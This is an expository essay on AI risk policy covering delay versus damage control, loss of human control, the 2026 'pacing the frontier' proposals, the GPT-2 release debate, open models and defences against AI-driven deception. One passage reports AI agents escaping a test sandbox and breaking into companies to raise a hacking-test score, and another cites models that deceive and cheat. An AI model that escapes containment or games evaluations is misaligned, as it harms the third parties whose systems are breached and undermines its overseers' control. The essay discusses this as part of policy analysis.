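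A steady trend may not be the right thing to look for, although it is fair to ask for one. Nielsen points out that two pieces of metal, each small enough for one person to carry, can destroy a city if someone brings them together in the right way. This would have seemed impossible to anyone who did not know the physics, and nobody could have predicted it from the history of explosives. He thinks that if research continues under present institutions, people will probably discover "recipes for ruin", his term for cheap and simple instructions for causing catastrophic damage.

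Damage control can do more in Nielsen's account than in Bostrom's example. Whether a recipe is ruinous can depend on what people have done beforehand, since a germ that would devastate one population may be harmless to an immune one. Only "dominant" recipes defeat every possible defence, and the sole protection against them is not to develop the technology. Nobody knows whether any such recipes exist that people could realistically discover.

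### When delay beats damage control

A government has to decide whether to pursue a dangerous technology before it knows whether the technology will cause irreparable harm. Bostrom imagines that scientists on the wartime atomic bomb project had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would not wait.

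Leaving rivals aside, the decision depends on what the delay achieves and what it costs. Suppose a technology brings $300 billion of benefits a year and does $200 billion of ordinary harm, of which damage control can remove 90%. Its release also has a 1% chance of setting off a catastrophe that halves world output for ten years, which is close to Bostrom's threshold. If world output is $100 trillion a year, the catastrophe costs $500 trillion, and the expected loss is $5 trillion. Damage control does not reduce this loss, but each year of research before release halves the chance of the catastrophe.

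The next table gives the losses over twenty years in trillions of dollars, leaving out the cost of the research and the preparations.

| Policy | Ordinary harm | Benefits given up | Expected loss from catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release, no preparation | 4.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Immediate release with damage control | 0.4 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Five-year delay, no damage control | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 4.7 |
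| Five-year delay, then damage control | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Damage control prevents $3.6 trillion of ordinary harm, but a five-year delay without damage control does better. This result depends on the length of the delay and the benefits people give up each year. The next table shows the total loss from delay alone, which must be below 5.4 to beat damage control.

| Length of delay | $300 billion a year | $400 billion a year | $500 billion a year |
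|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 2 years | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| 5 years | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| 10 years | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 15 years | 5.5 | 7.0 | 8.5 |

At $300 billion a year, one or two years of research leaves too much of the danger in place, and fifteen years gives up too many benefits. At $500 billion, damage control is the better choice however long the delay is.

The assumed 1% chance of catastrophe matters just as much, and in practice nobody could know it that precisely. At $300 billion a year, damage control is better than the five-year delay if the chance is below about 0.85%. Adding the delay to damage control is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 0.3%. Two experts who put the chance at 0.1% and 1% would therefore disagree about the policy even if they agreed about everything else.

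Waiting can be dangerous too. Bostrom notes that people keep dying of causes that better technology might prevent, and that a civilisation may meet some other disaster while it waits. If the technology would remove another danger that has a 0.1% chance each year of doing the same damage, each year of delay adds $500 billion in expected losses, and the five-year delay on its own is worse than damage control. Someone who regards extinction as infinitely bad still has to make these comparisons, because almost any policy, including delay, carries some chance of it.

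### AI systems that escape human control

The damage might be irreversible if AI systems escaped human control. Toner limits the buffer argument to misuse because people have long experience of new technologies putting powerful tools into the wrong hands, but no experience of machines more capable than themselves.

Bernardi and colleagues apply adaptation to a gradual loss of control that can happen without anyone intending it. Companies, governments and armies hand decisions to AI systems because the systems seem better or cheaper. The initial harm occurs when AI systems make important decisions on a large scale and no human can effectively oversee them. The impact could range from a few terrible decisions to a permanent loss of control over society.

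To avoid the harm, they suggest restricting automation in the most important roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new drugs. For defence, they suggest audits, protection for whistleblowers, and human approval of some decisions, as a 2023 American bill proposed for nuclear launches. As a remedy, agencies could remove harmful AI systems from positions of power, as competition authorities act against companies that harm consumers.

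These measures are sensible while people can still carry them out. An agency can remove an AI executive if the courts and the police still answer to humans and the system does not resist. Bernardi and colleagues warn that people may need AI auditors to check the work of other AI systems, and that some harm may be permanent if it goes unchecked even for a while. Adaptation can therefore prevent a gradual loss of control, but it is a poor way to reverse one and would do even less against a system that took control suddenly.

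The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence both for and against relying on damage control. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment and broke into at least two companies to score higher on a hacking test. Damage control worked as it should: Hugging Face could investigate, OpenAI paused its training, and other developers could learn from the mistake. But *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over computers across the entire internet. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, though he acknowledged less severe incidents at his own company.

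Even if AI systems were kept under control, people could still use them to do harm. As Nielsen points out, a perfectly obedient system could do enormous damage on behalf of a dictator or a doomsday cult.

### Why the frontier is easier to contain

Loss of control is mainly a worry about the most advanced systems, and containing those is a different task from denying everyone a fixed capability. Suppose the most advanced model costs $1 billion to train this year, and the cost of matching it falls to a third each year. In five years anyone with about $4 million can train a model as good as this year's best, and a government that wants to prevent this may have to watch thousands of organisations. If the cost of training the most advanced model doubles each year, it will be $32 billion by then, and a government concerned only with that model will have a handful of companies to watch.

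Bernardi and colleagues likewise expect limits on relative performance to stay feasible for longer than limits on absolute performance. Toner doubts that controls built into chips would stop terrorists, but thinks they might help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement on advanced AI.

A person can therefore support one kind of containment without the other. Amodei wants to slow the most advanced development and stop large-scale distillation, but Anthropic says it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

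If only the leading companies slow down, the followers will catch up, and the best open-weight models are only months behind. To be effective, a limit on frontier development has to cover the followers too.

### The proposals of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from AI company employees, concerned this kind of containment. More than 1,200 people asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted to be able to slow development if it ever became necessary, but did not call for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

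In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz supports this by arguing, much as Bostrom does, that it will be too late if companies and governments do not lay the groundwork in advance. This groundwork is far less intrusive than Bostrom's, because inspectors would watch a few companies and their computers rather than the whole population. OpenAI also backed the effort. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios. Slowing frontier development would then be another way to lengthen the adaptation buffer.

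In September Amodei went further and called for a slower pace now. He thought earlier proposals to pause had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of 2023. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so there is more to study. He believed an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on common limits with government support, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

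In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for an American law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Amodei still rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

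Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI would be a waiting period after each new frontier model, during which its developer could not use that model to improve future ones. He recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

How much a wait slows progress depends on how long it takes to build the next model. The table below assumes that nobody works on the next model during the wait, and uses 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range.

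| Time to build the next model | Models per year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| 5 days | 73.0 | 19.2 | 4.6 |

A 14-day wait makes little difference at first, but it cuts the number of new models by almost three quarters if AI can build its successor in five days. With a 75-day wait, a company can never produce five a year. The rule is therefore best suited to runaway improvement, which is what Amodei most fears. In practice it would slow development less than the table suggests, because staff and older models could keep working during the wait. It also doesn't limit how much better each new model is.

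Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a substantial share of a company's lead, but a small fraction of the extra year or two he had hoped for.

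### Objections to pacing

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry, and above all the company that is winning, set the pace. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public sale of shares. Amodei had compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answers that those supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties.

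The November plan partly meets this objection, since Amodei asked for a law. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and companies to stay liable for harm they negligently cause even if they comply with the law. But the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days supports Karpf's main point, because a company under pressure from investors and rivals chose a much weaker limit for itself than its chief executive thinks the law should require.

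Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about liability and state laws but considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. Amodei argues that a leading company can draw its rivals towards safer practices, but admits that its lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because rivals copy the race towards superintelligence along with the safety measures. If so, Anthropic would do more good by slowing down further, though a rival less interested in safety might then take the lead.

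It is uncertain whether Congress will act. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan got a cool reception outside Anthropic. Democratic leaders have called for AI legislation, and their party takes control of both houses in January 2027. However, Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may be unenthusiastic.

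An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei proposes to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking agreements on safety. The two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting incidents. The chip controls let American companies slow down somewhat, but only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers.

Even if every leading developer kept to the limit, it would only delay more dangerous systems, which others could later match more cheaply. Researchers could use the delay to find and publish better ways of controlling such systems, but they could not make every later developer use those methods.

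## The release of GPT-2 and the case for open language models

AI developers first argued in public about delaying a language model in 2019, when the models were far weaker than they are now. On 14 February OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a few lines of text with several fairly coherent paragraphs. When OpenAI gave it the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it went on to describe the discoveries of a Dr Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk, so it published only the smallest of four versions.

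Many language researchers dismissed this as a publicity stunt, since GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model OpenAI had published the year before. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, took the danger more seriously. He estimated that someone else could train the full model in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A foreign government that wanted to disrupt an election could easily afford this, but many of the small organisations that might expose its campaign could not. Howard could not decide whether withholding the model was worse than publishing it without warning, which would have given nobody time to prepare.

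OpenAI's staff were also thinking about later models when they delayed GPT-2. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, reports that a senior member of OpenAI called the decision partly "a symbolic thing". The staff expected much more capable systems within a few years, and wanted researchers to get used to asking whether to publish before a mistake could be disastrous. The delay could therefore be useful as practice even if GPT-2 proved fairly harmless.

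### What OpenAI learned in nine months

In May OpenAI announced a staged release of the larger versions, those with more parameters (also called weights). At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to rate how credible they found texts written by the three largest.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
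| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The largest version scored only 0.19 points higher than the model OpenAI had published eleven weeks earlier, and OpenAI gave this small gain as a reason to publish it. The change was much larger when compared with having no such model at all. In an earlier test with hand-picked articles, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. Kreps and McCain also found that readers who noticed factual errors often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

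OpenAI built a detector that recognised text from the largest version of GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy, which it considered too low for use without other evidence. Suppose a forum receives a million posts a day, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of both human and machine posts. It will catch 9,500 machine-written posts but wrongly flag 49,500 written by people, so about five out of six flags will be false. At 99.9% accuracy, which OpenAI had estimated in August was the minimum for a working system, only about one in eleven would be false. The detector also did worse on short texts, which are most of what people post.

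A weak detector of machine-written text can still be useful if it rarely flags human writing by mistake. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes an experiment at the Middlebury Institute in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing. The model produced fairly consistent propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. An existing detector missed most of these texts but almost never flagged human writing. If it flagged even one or two per cent of a network's posts, investigators would therefore have good reason to suspect that the network was using a language model.

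OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it published the full model on 5 November. Its staff had watched public forums where people discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but found no sign that anyone had written the necessary code. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2, and they acknowledge that governments and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe.

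### Copies by students and companies

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several companies followed OpenAI's example and kept their larger models private. One of them, the Israeli company AI21, did so even though it thought OpenAI was overestimating the danger of fake news. Shevlane suggests that companies find such restraint easier than universities do, because company managers worry about bad press and can block a publication.

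In June 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich with no manager to stop him, announced that he had trained a model as large as the full GPT-2. The work took him about 200 hours, and Google provided free computing time. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he promised to publish the model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. He suspected OpenAI of hoarding information out of greed, and he hoped wide access would make people face how easily online text can mislead them.

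OpenAI's staff spent an hour telling Leahy more about disinformation campaigns, which weakened his confidence but did not change his mind. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, then made a different argument. He thought GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but he expected someone to eventually build a dangerous model. By then, he argued, researchers would need to be able to delay a release without others mocking them or rushing out a copy. This persuaded Leahy, and within about a week of his announcement he decided to keep his model private.

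His copy also turned out to be poor. Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing among. Leahy reported in *Addendum* that GPT-2 scored 8.63 on one test of long passages, while his model scored 109.47. He thought his model was probably less dangerous than the smallest version of GPT-2. He still withheld it, partly because someone might have used it as a shortcut to a better model, and partly because publishing it would have undermined his point about cooperation.

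Two months later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no previous experience with language models, published a copy that scored about as well as the original on most tests. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues estimated that training it cost about $50,000 and argued that so many others could make a copy that secrecy was pointless. They also thought that defenders needed such models to recognise machine-written text. In September the software company Salesforce published its own, slightly larger model.

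The delay ended as one would expect from the unilateralist's curse. If six groups each had a one-in-four chance of publishing, the chance that at least one would publish was 82%, so Leahy's restraint could help only if the others also held back. Leahy and the Brown students depended on free computing time from Google, which, according to Gokaslan, wanted to show that its chips were good for training large models. Google's help removed the main obstacle to copying GPT-2, which was the cost of training.

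Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success, because a malicious person could not have downloaded a comparable model for four to seven months. When Stability AI tried a similar approach in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). But as an adaptation buffer, OpenAI's delay produced mostly research. In November, newspapers and social media sites still had no reliable way to recognise machine-written text.

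### EleutherAI's argument

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a much larger successor with 175 billion parameters. It never published the weights and instead sold access to the model on its own servers. That July, Leahy and two others founded EleutherAI to build an open equivalent, and in 2021 the group defended the project with four claims.

1. More than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when the paper appeared, because it showed that the model was possible and fairly simple to build.
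2. The worst 1% of dangerous actors will probably do more than 99% of the harm, and nobody can keep the technology from them.
3. Secrecy is not security, so society should study the possible attacks and develop countermeasures.
4. Important safety research requires access to large models, which most researchers cannot afford to train.

Later events partly support the claim that the paper did nearly all the damage. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind produced a better model within seven months, but no one published an equally good one for 23 months, until Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022. EleutherAI's largest model, from that February, had 20 billion parameters. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) found that the main obstacle was access to enough computing power. By one rough estimate, developing GPT-3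 had cost $49 million, including failed experiments, and Meta's copy still cost about $6 million.

So for almost two years, people without millions of dollars could not run a model as good as GPT-3 on their own machines, although the method for building one was public knowledge. How much harm this prevented depends on what they would have done with such a model. EleutherAI doesn't explain how it calculated its figure of 99%, and we can't calculate it from the dates alone.

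### The worst one per cent

The claim about the worst 1% is the most important, because it would explain why two years without an open model achieved little. OpenAI partly agreed. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that staged release mainly affects people with low or moderate skills and resources. It is less clear what this implies about whether to release a model. Howard thought that rich attackers would get the technology anyway, and was undecided about release. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, agreed about rich attackers, but concluded in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that governments needed to regulate how companies use such models, and that withholding GPT-2 gave them some time to do so.

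Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 groups would use a model to do $100 million of damage a year if they all had it. The worst ten would do $99 million of that, and the other 990 would do $1 million. If the worst ten already have an equivalent model, withholding another copy prevents at most $1 million of damage a year, and release is the better choice if its benefits are even slightly greater than that. The premise that the worst groups already have such a model therefore supports release by reducing the benefits needed to justify it. EleutherAI still needs its claims about countermeasures and research to show that release has any benefits.

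The calculation changes if the worst ten groups do not have the technology yet. If they need seven months to build it, as DeepMind did, withholding it prevents about $58 million in damage from those ten alone. Withholding it from the other 990 groups would take 58 years to prevent as much. When a few groups do nearly all the harm, even a brief delay for those few is very valuable. That premise supports release by a follower like EleutherAI, which was copying a system that its richest opponents could already match, but it gives the company that builds a system first a reason to wait.

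EleutherAI also assumes that the most dangerous groups are well funded. This is plausible for election interference, where a government may employ hundreds of people, but less so for violence, where the worst attackers may be poor and fanatical. If three of the ten could not afford to build the model, and each would do $9.9 million of damage a year, withholding it would save about $31 million a year as long as they had no other way to get it. "The top 1%" can mean the people with the most resources or the people who would do the most harm, and the argument works only if the two groups largely overlap.

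### Secrecy and the Photoshop comparison

The slogan that secrecy is not security comes from computer security. A good lock keeps burglars out even if they know how it works, because they still lack the key. EleutherAI used the slogan against companies that withheld their models. OpenAI had also used it to explain why it could not rely on secrecy after describing GPT-2 and releasing the smaller versions. But a model's weights are in some ways more like the key than the design of the lock, since someone who has read the GPT-3 paper still has to spend millions of dollars to get equivalent weights. Security researchers also keep flaws secret for a while so that companies can repair them. The slogan is therefore a poor argument against delaying a release, though it is a good warning against relying on secrecy alone or forever.

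EleutherAI also compared language models to Photoshop, which society had not banned or stopped people from studying. Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient, had developed this comparison there in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones. Knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from an explosion, but people who know that photographs can be faked are harder to fool. Deceptive technologies therefore lose most of their power once the public understands them, and Zhang thought publishing them was the best way to spread that understanding. He accepted a short delay for particularly dangerous ones if the developer committed to a release date.

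Zhang also argued that GPT-2's writing was too incoherent to be dangerous. According to a later correction, he had linked to the wrong page of samples, and the real ones were much closer to the hand-picked stories.

Zelikman replied that text is different because people use it for almost everything they tell one another. He was especially worried about astroturfing, in which a few people pretend to be a large popular movement. Someone had done this with fake comments to the U.S. Federal Communications Commission, but almost all of them followed the same few templates, which exposed the campaign. A language model could write a different comment every time. Readers who knew this would still not know which comments came from real people. They could insist on proof of identity and lose anonymous discussion, or trust only people they knew and hear mostly from people who agreed with them.

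Zelikman's reply shows that the comparison with Photoshop fails for comments sent in bulk. Readers can ignore a single photograph they doubt, but a government that ignores a million suspect comments also ignores the real people who wrote some of them. Zhang's argument is stronger for a single fake news article, though the readers at Cornell explained away errors, which suggests that people are not naturally suspicious.

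### Access for safety research

Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI's experience with detectors gives some reason to doubt that claim. The company based its best detector on RoBERTa, a model designed to analyse text rather than write it, and this detector worked better than one of the same size based on GPT-2. Researchers needed samples of GPT-2's writing to train such a detector, but not the model's weights, and OpenAI had published samples from all four versions in May.

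Some research requires access to a model's weights. People who study how a model's internal calculations produce its answers have to look inside it, and some abilities appear only in large models. A developer could share the weights with selected researchers, but neither of the two methods tried in 2019 worked very well. OpenAI negotiated legal agreements with its outside partners and announced only four partners. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a similar model built to write fake news, sent its largest version to researchers who asked by email, after its lead author looked up their names on Google. This process let in more people than OpenAI's did but would not have stopped a competent impostor.

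This is still EleutherAI's most convincing claim. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, called open models a lifeline for academic research in 2026, while accepting that there are valid safety reasons to restrict them. But EleutherAI's claim is hard to reconcile with the argument that almost anyone can build such a model. If researchers cannot afford to build one, many criminals cannot either, so publishing a model helps both groups.

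### EleutherAI's exception and Leahy's later policy

EleutherAI made an exception for models of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, nearly 6,000 times as many as GPT-3. It was confident about publishing a model like GPT-3 because GPT-3 had existed for about a year without causing a catastrophe, but no one would have such experience with the larger model. EleutherAI's argument for release therefore doesn't cover the hardest decisions, which concern the first system of its kind. The exception also conflicts with the claim that announcing a model does nearly all the damage. If that were always true, a developer would gain little by withholding the quadrillion-parameter model unless it also kept the model's existence secret.

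Leahy later adopted something close to this policy. In 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company that keeps its models and research private by default and makes exceptions case by case. EleutherAI, by contrast, had published its models unless it found a reason to withhold them. Leahy did not renounce those releases, and said EleutherAI had never had a rule of publishing everything. He still thought the main danger lay in knowing that large models were possible and improved predictably with size. Someone who believes this can consistently publish a copy of GPT-3, since that knowledge is already public, and keep a new discovery secret.

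### Marginal risk

Much of this dispute is about what to compare an open model with. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose to judge open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add to what people could already do with closed models or older technology. A model that explains how to make a poison adds little if any library has the same instructions. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of the analysis:

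1. Specify the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that exist without them.
4. Show how much risk the open model adds.
5. Consider how hard it is to defend against this added risk.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

For GPT-2, this analysis would have started with the people governments and companies already paid to post propaganda. Suppose such a group spends $1.00 to write each comment and $0.50 to post it from an account that looks real. If a language model cuts the cost of writing to one cent, the total falls from $1.50 to $0.51. The group can then post about three times as many comments for the same money, even though writing has become a hundred times cheaper. Social media companies could reduce the added risk further by making convincing accounts harder to create, which doesn't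 require detecting machine-written text.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to existing research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They concluded that the marginal risk was low in some cases, but that there was too little evidence to determine it in others. Researchers often disagreed because they had examined different steps of the framework. For example, one study might show that a model gives dangerous information without checking whether the same information was already online. This criticism is fair, but a lack of evidence does not show that the remaining cases are safe.

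Marginal risk also depends on when the comparison is made, because each open model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. If ten successive releases each raise the expected damage by 7%, each may look acceptable, but together they nearly double it. OpenAI's reasoning about the last 0.19 points of credibility had the same weakness. A developer can partly correct for this by also comparing each new model with what was available at some fixed date, such as five years earlier. A government can use that comparison to judge how much more preparation is necessary, although it will not show that withholding this particular model would help.

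### The fears of 2019 in hindsight

GPT-2 did not flood the internet with fake news. But OpenAI's November 2019 report that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse told readers little about the danger, partly because OpenAI had not yet published the full model. The smallest version had been available for nine months and the second largest for eleven weeks. Nine months would have been a short test even if the full model had been public from the start. If someone initially thought there was a 50% chance that GPT-2 was dangerous, and expected a dangerous model to show visible misuse at a rate of 0.3 per year, such a model would still have an 80% chance of showing none in its first nine months. Seeing no misuse in that time should therefore lower their estimate that GPT-2 was dangerous only from 50% to 44%.

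The fears were more accurate about GPT-2's successors. By 2024 OpenAI was reporting that propagandists in Russia, China and Iran had used its models to write comments and articles, though few of these seem to have reached a large audience. Keeping the weights private had not stopped the propagandists from using the models, but it meant they had to do so on OpenAI's servers, which let OpenAI notice them and close their accounts.

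Nobody could have kept GPT-2 scarce for long, because criminals who could not afford to copy it in 2019 could do so once training became cheaper. According to Willison, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calculated in January 2026 that OpenAI had spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 and that he could now train a slightly better model in three hours for $73. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

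OpenAI's later decisions about openness are a poor guide to how dangerous its models were, because it also had commercial motives. In an October 2022 email quoted by Willison (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed releasing an open model about as capable as GPT-3. One reason he gave was to discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new competitors to raise money. In January 2025 he said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about publishing weights, according to Willison (2025). That August the company published the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2.

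Jack Clark, who defended the 2019 decision as OpenAI's policy director and later co-founded Anthropic, looked back on it in 2024. Willison (2024) reports in *GPT-2 five years later* that Clark compared forecasting AI to investing, where someone can be right about what will happen but lose money by being wrong about when. Clark now prefers a few policies that are useful in many possible futures to a large bet on one, and warns that governments rarely give up powers once they have them (*GPT2 five years on*). This is a stronger argument against a permanent licensing system than against what OpenAI did in 2019. OpenAI acted too early, but it needed no new law and could reverse its decision within nine months.

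## Limiting social harm from language models already in wide use

OpenAI could delay GPT-2 because almost nobody had it yet. More than a billion people now use AI, mostly for ordinary things like drafting a letter or asking for advice. Some of the harm comes from ordinary users who aren't attacking anyone, such as an employer who hires one graduate instead of two, a student who lets a chatbot write an essay, or a teenager who confides in one every night.

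Premise 1, that the technology will spread whatever any one holder does, has already come true for language models, so secrecy is no longer an option. A government could still keep stronger models from the public, but existing ones are good enough to write essays and imitate voices. Engineers also have no single flaw to patch, because the model is usually doing what its user wants. The harm is often inseparable from a benefit. When an employer saves a salary by not hiring the second graduate, a rule that prevented the graduate's loss would also prevent the employer's saving.

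Limiting social harm from language models is easier in one respect than stopping hackers. As with road safety, most people don't want the harm, so fewer will try to get around protections.

When a technology does a little harm to each of many people, a weak measure that reaches everyone can do more good than a strong one that reaches few. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a billion people each lose $10 a year. A training course that halves the loss for the 2% of people who take it saves $100 million a year. A change to popular products that cuts everyone's loss by only 5% saves $500 million a year.

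### Deception and persuasion

Attackers who want to deceive people can use language models to write to each victim individually, and voice software to sound like a victim's daughter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake sexual images are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or serious they are.

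Experiments are better evidence of what the technology can do than of the damage it has done. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80% of the time. They recognised artificial voices as such only about 60% of the time, not much better than guessing.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss politics with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. The researchers recruited people to hold these conversations, but a real campaign would first have to get voters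 to talk to its chatbot.

The same ability can also correct false beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports that a short conversation with a model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest using criminal penalties and checks that social media users are human to avoid election manipulation, and awareness campaigns, provenance marks and detectors to defend against it. As a remedy, officials could investigate openly and, in an extreme case, rerun the vote.

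A provenance mark is a signed record, attached to a file, that identifies the camera or program that made the file. It helps only if every website keeps the record and shows it to viewers. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test with an AI-generated video that carried such a mark. Only YouTube told viewers the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. A missing mark proves little, because most genuine files don't have one either.

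A watermark hides a signal in the text itself. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposes a method that randomly splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before each word is chosen, using the previous word to determine the split. The software then makes the model more likely to choose a green word. Readers notice nothing, but a program that knows the rule can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, unmarked text will contain about 50% green words, so a much higher share suggests a watermark.

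| Text | Green words | Chance that unmarked text has at least as many |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unedited | 140 | 1 in 130 million |
| 200 words, after heavy rewording | 120 | 1 in 350 |
| 20 words, unedited | 14 | 1 in 17 |

A watermark is excellent evidence that a model wrote a long, unedited text, but it is nearly useless for a short comment. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) compared users' ratings of nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini, with and without a watermark, and found no loss of quality. This removes one objection to using watermarks, but it doesn't show that they reduce deception. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can turn the watermark off, so scammers may avoid it while honest users' text still carries it.

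*Personhood credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes that an institution issue each person one digital credential, which shows a website that its holder is a real person without revealing who. This proof of personhood doesn't depend on recognising machine-written text. If a propagandist who wanted 10,000 accounts had to rent a credential for each at $20, the campaign would cost $200,000 more. However, credential holders could still paste in a chatbot's words, and people without identity documents might be unable to speak online.

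Teaching people to recognise manipulation has had small effects at best. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) found that YouTube users who were shown short videos about common tricks, such as emotional language and false choices, became about 5% better at identifying them when tested within a day. The videos cost about five cents a view, so they could still be worthwhile. But *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed tests of games with the same purpose and found that players had mainly become more suspicious of everything, including true stories.

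Workplace training may do even less. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) reports an eight-month trial with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system. People who received training after falling for a simulated phishing message failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained colleagues.

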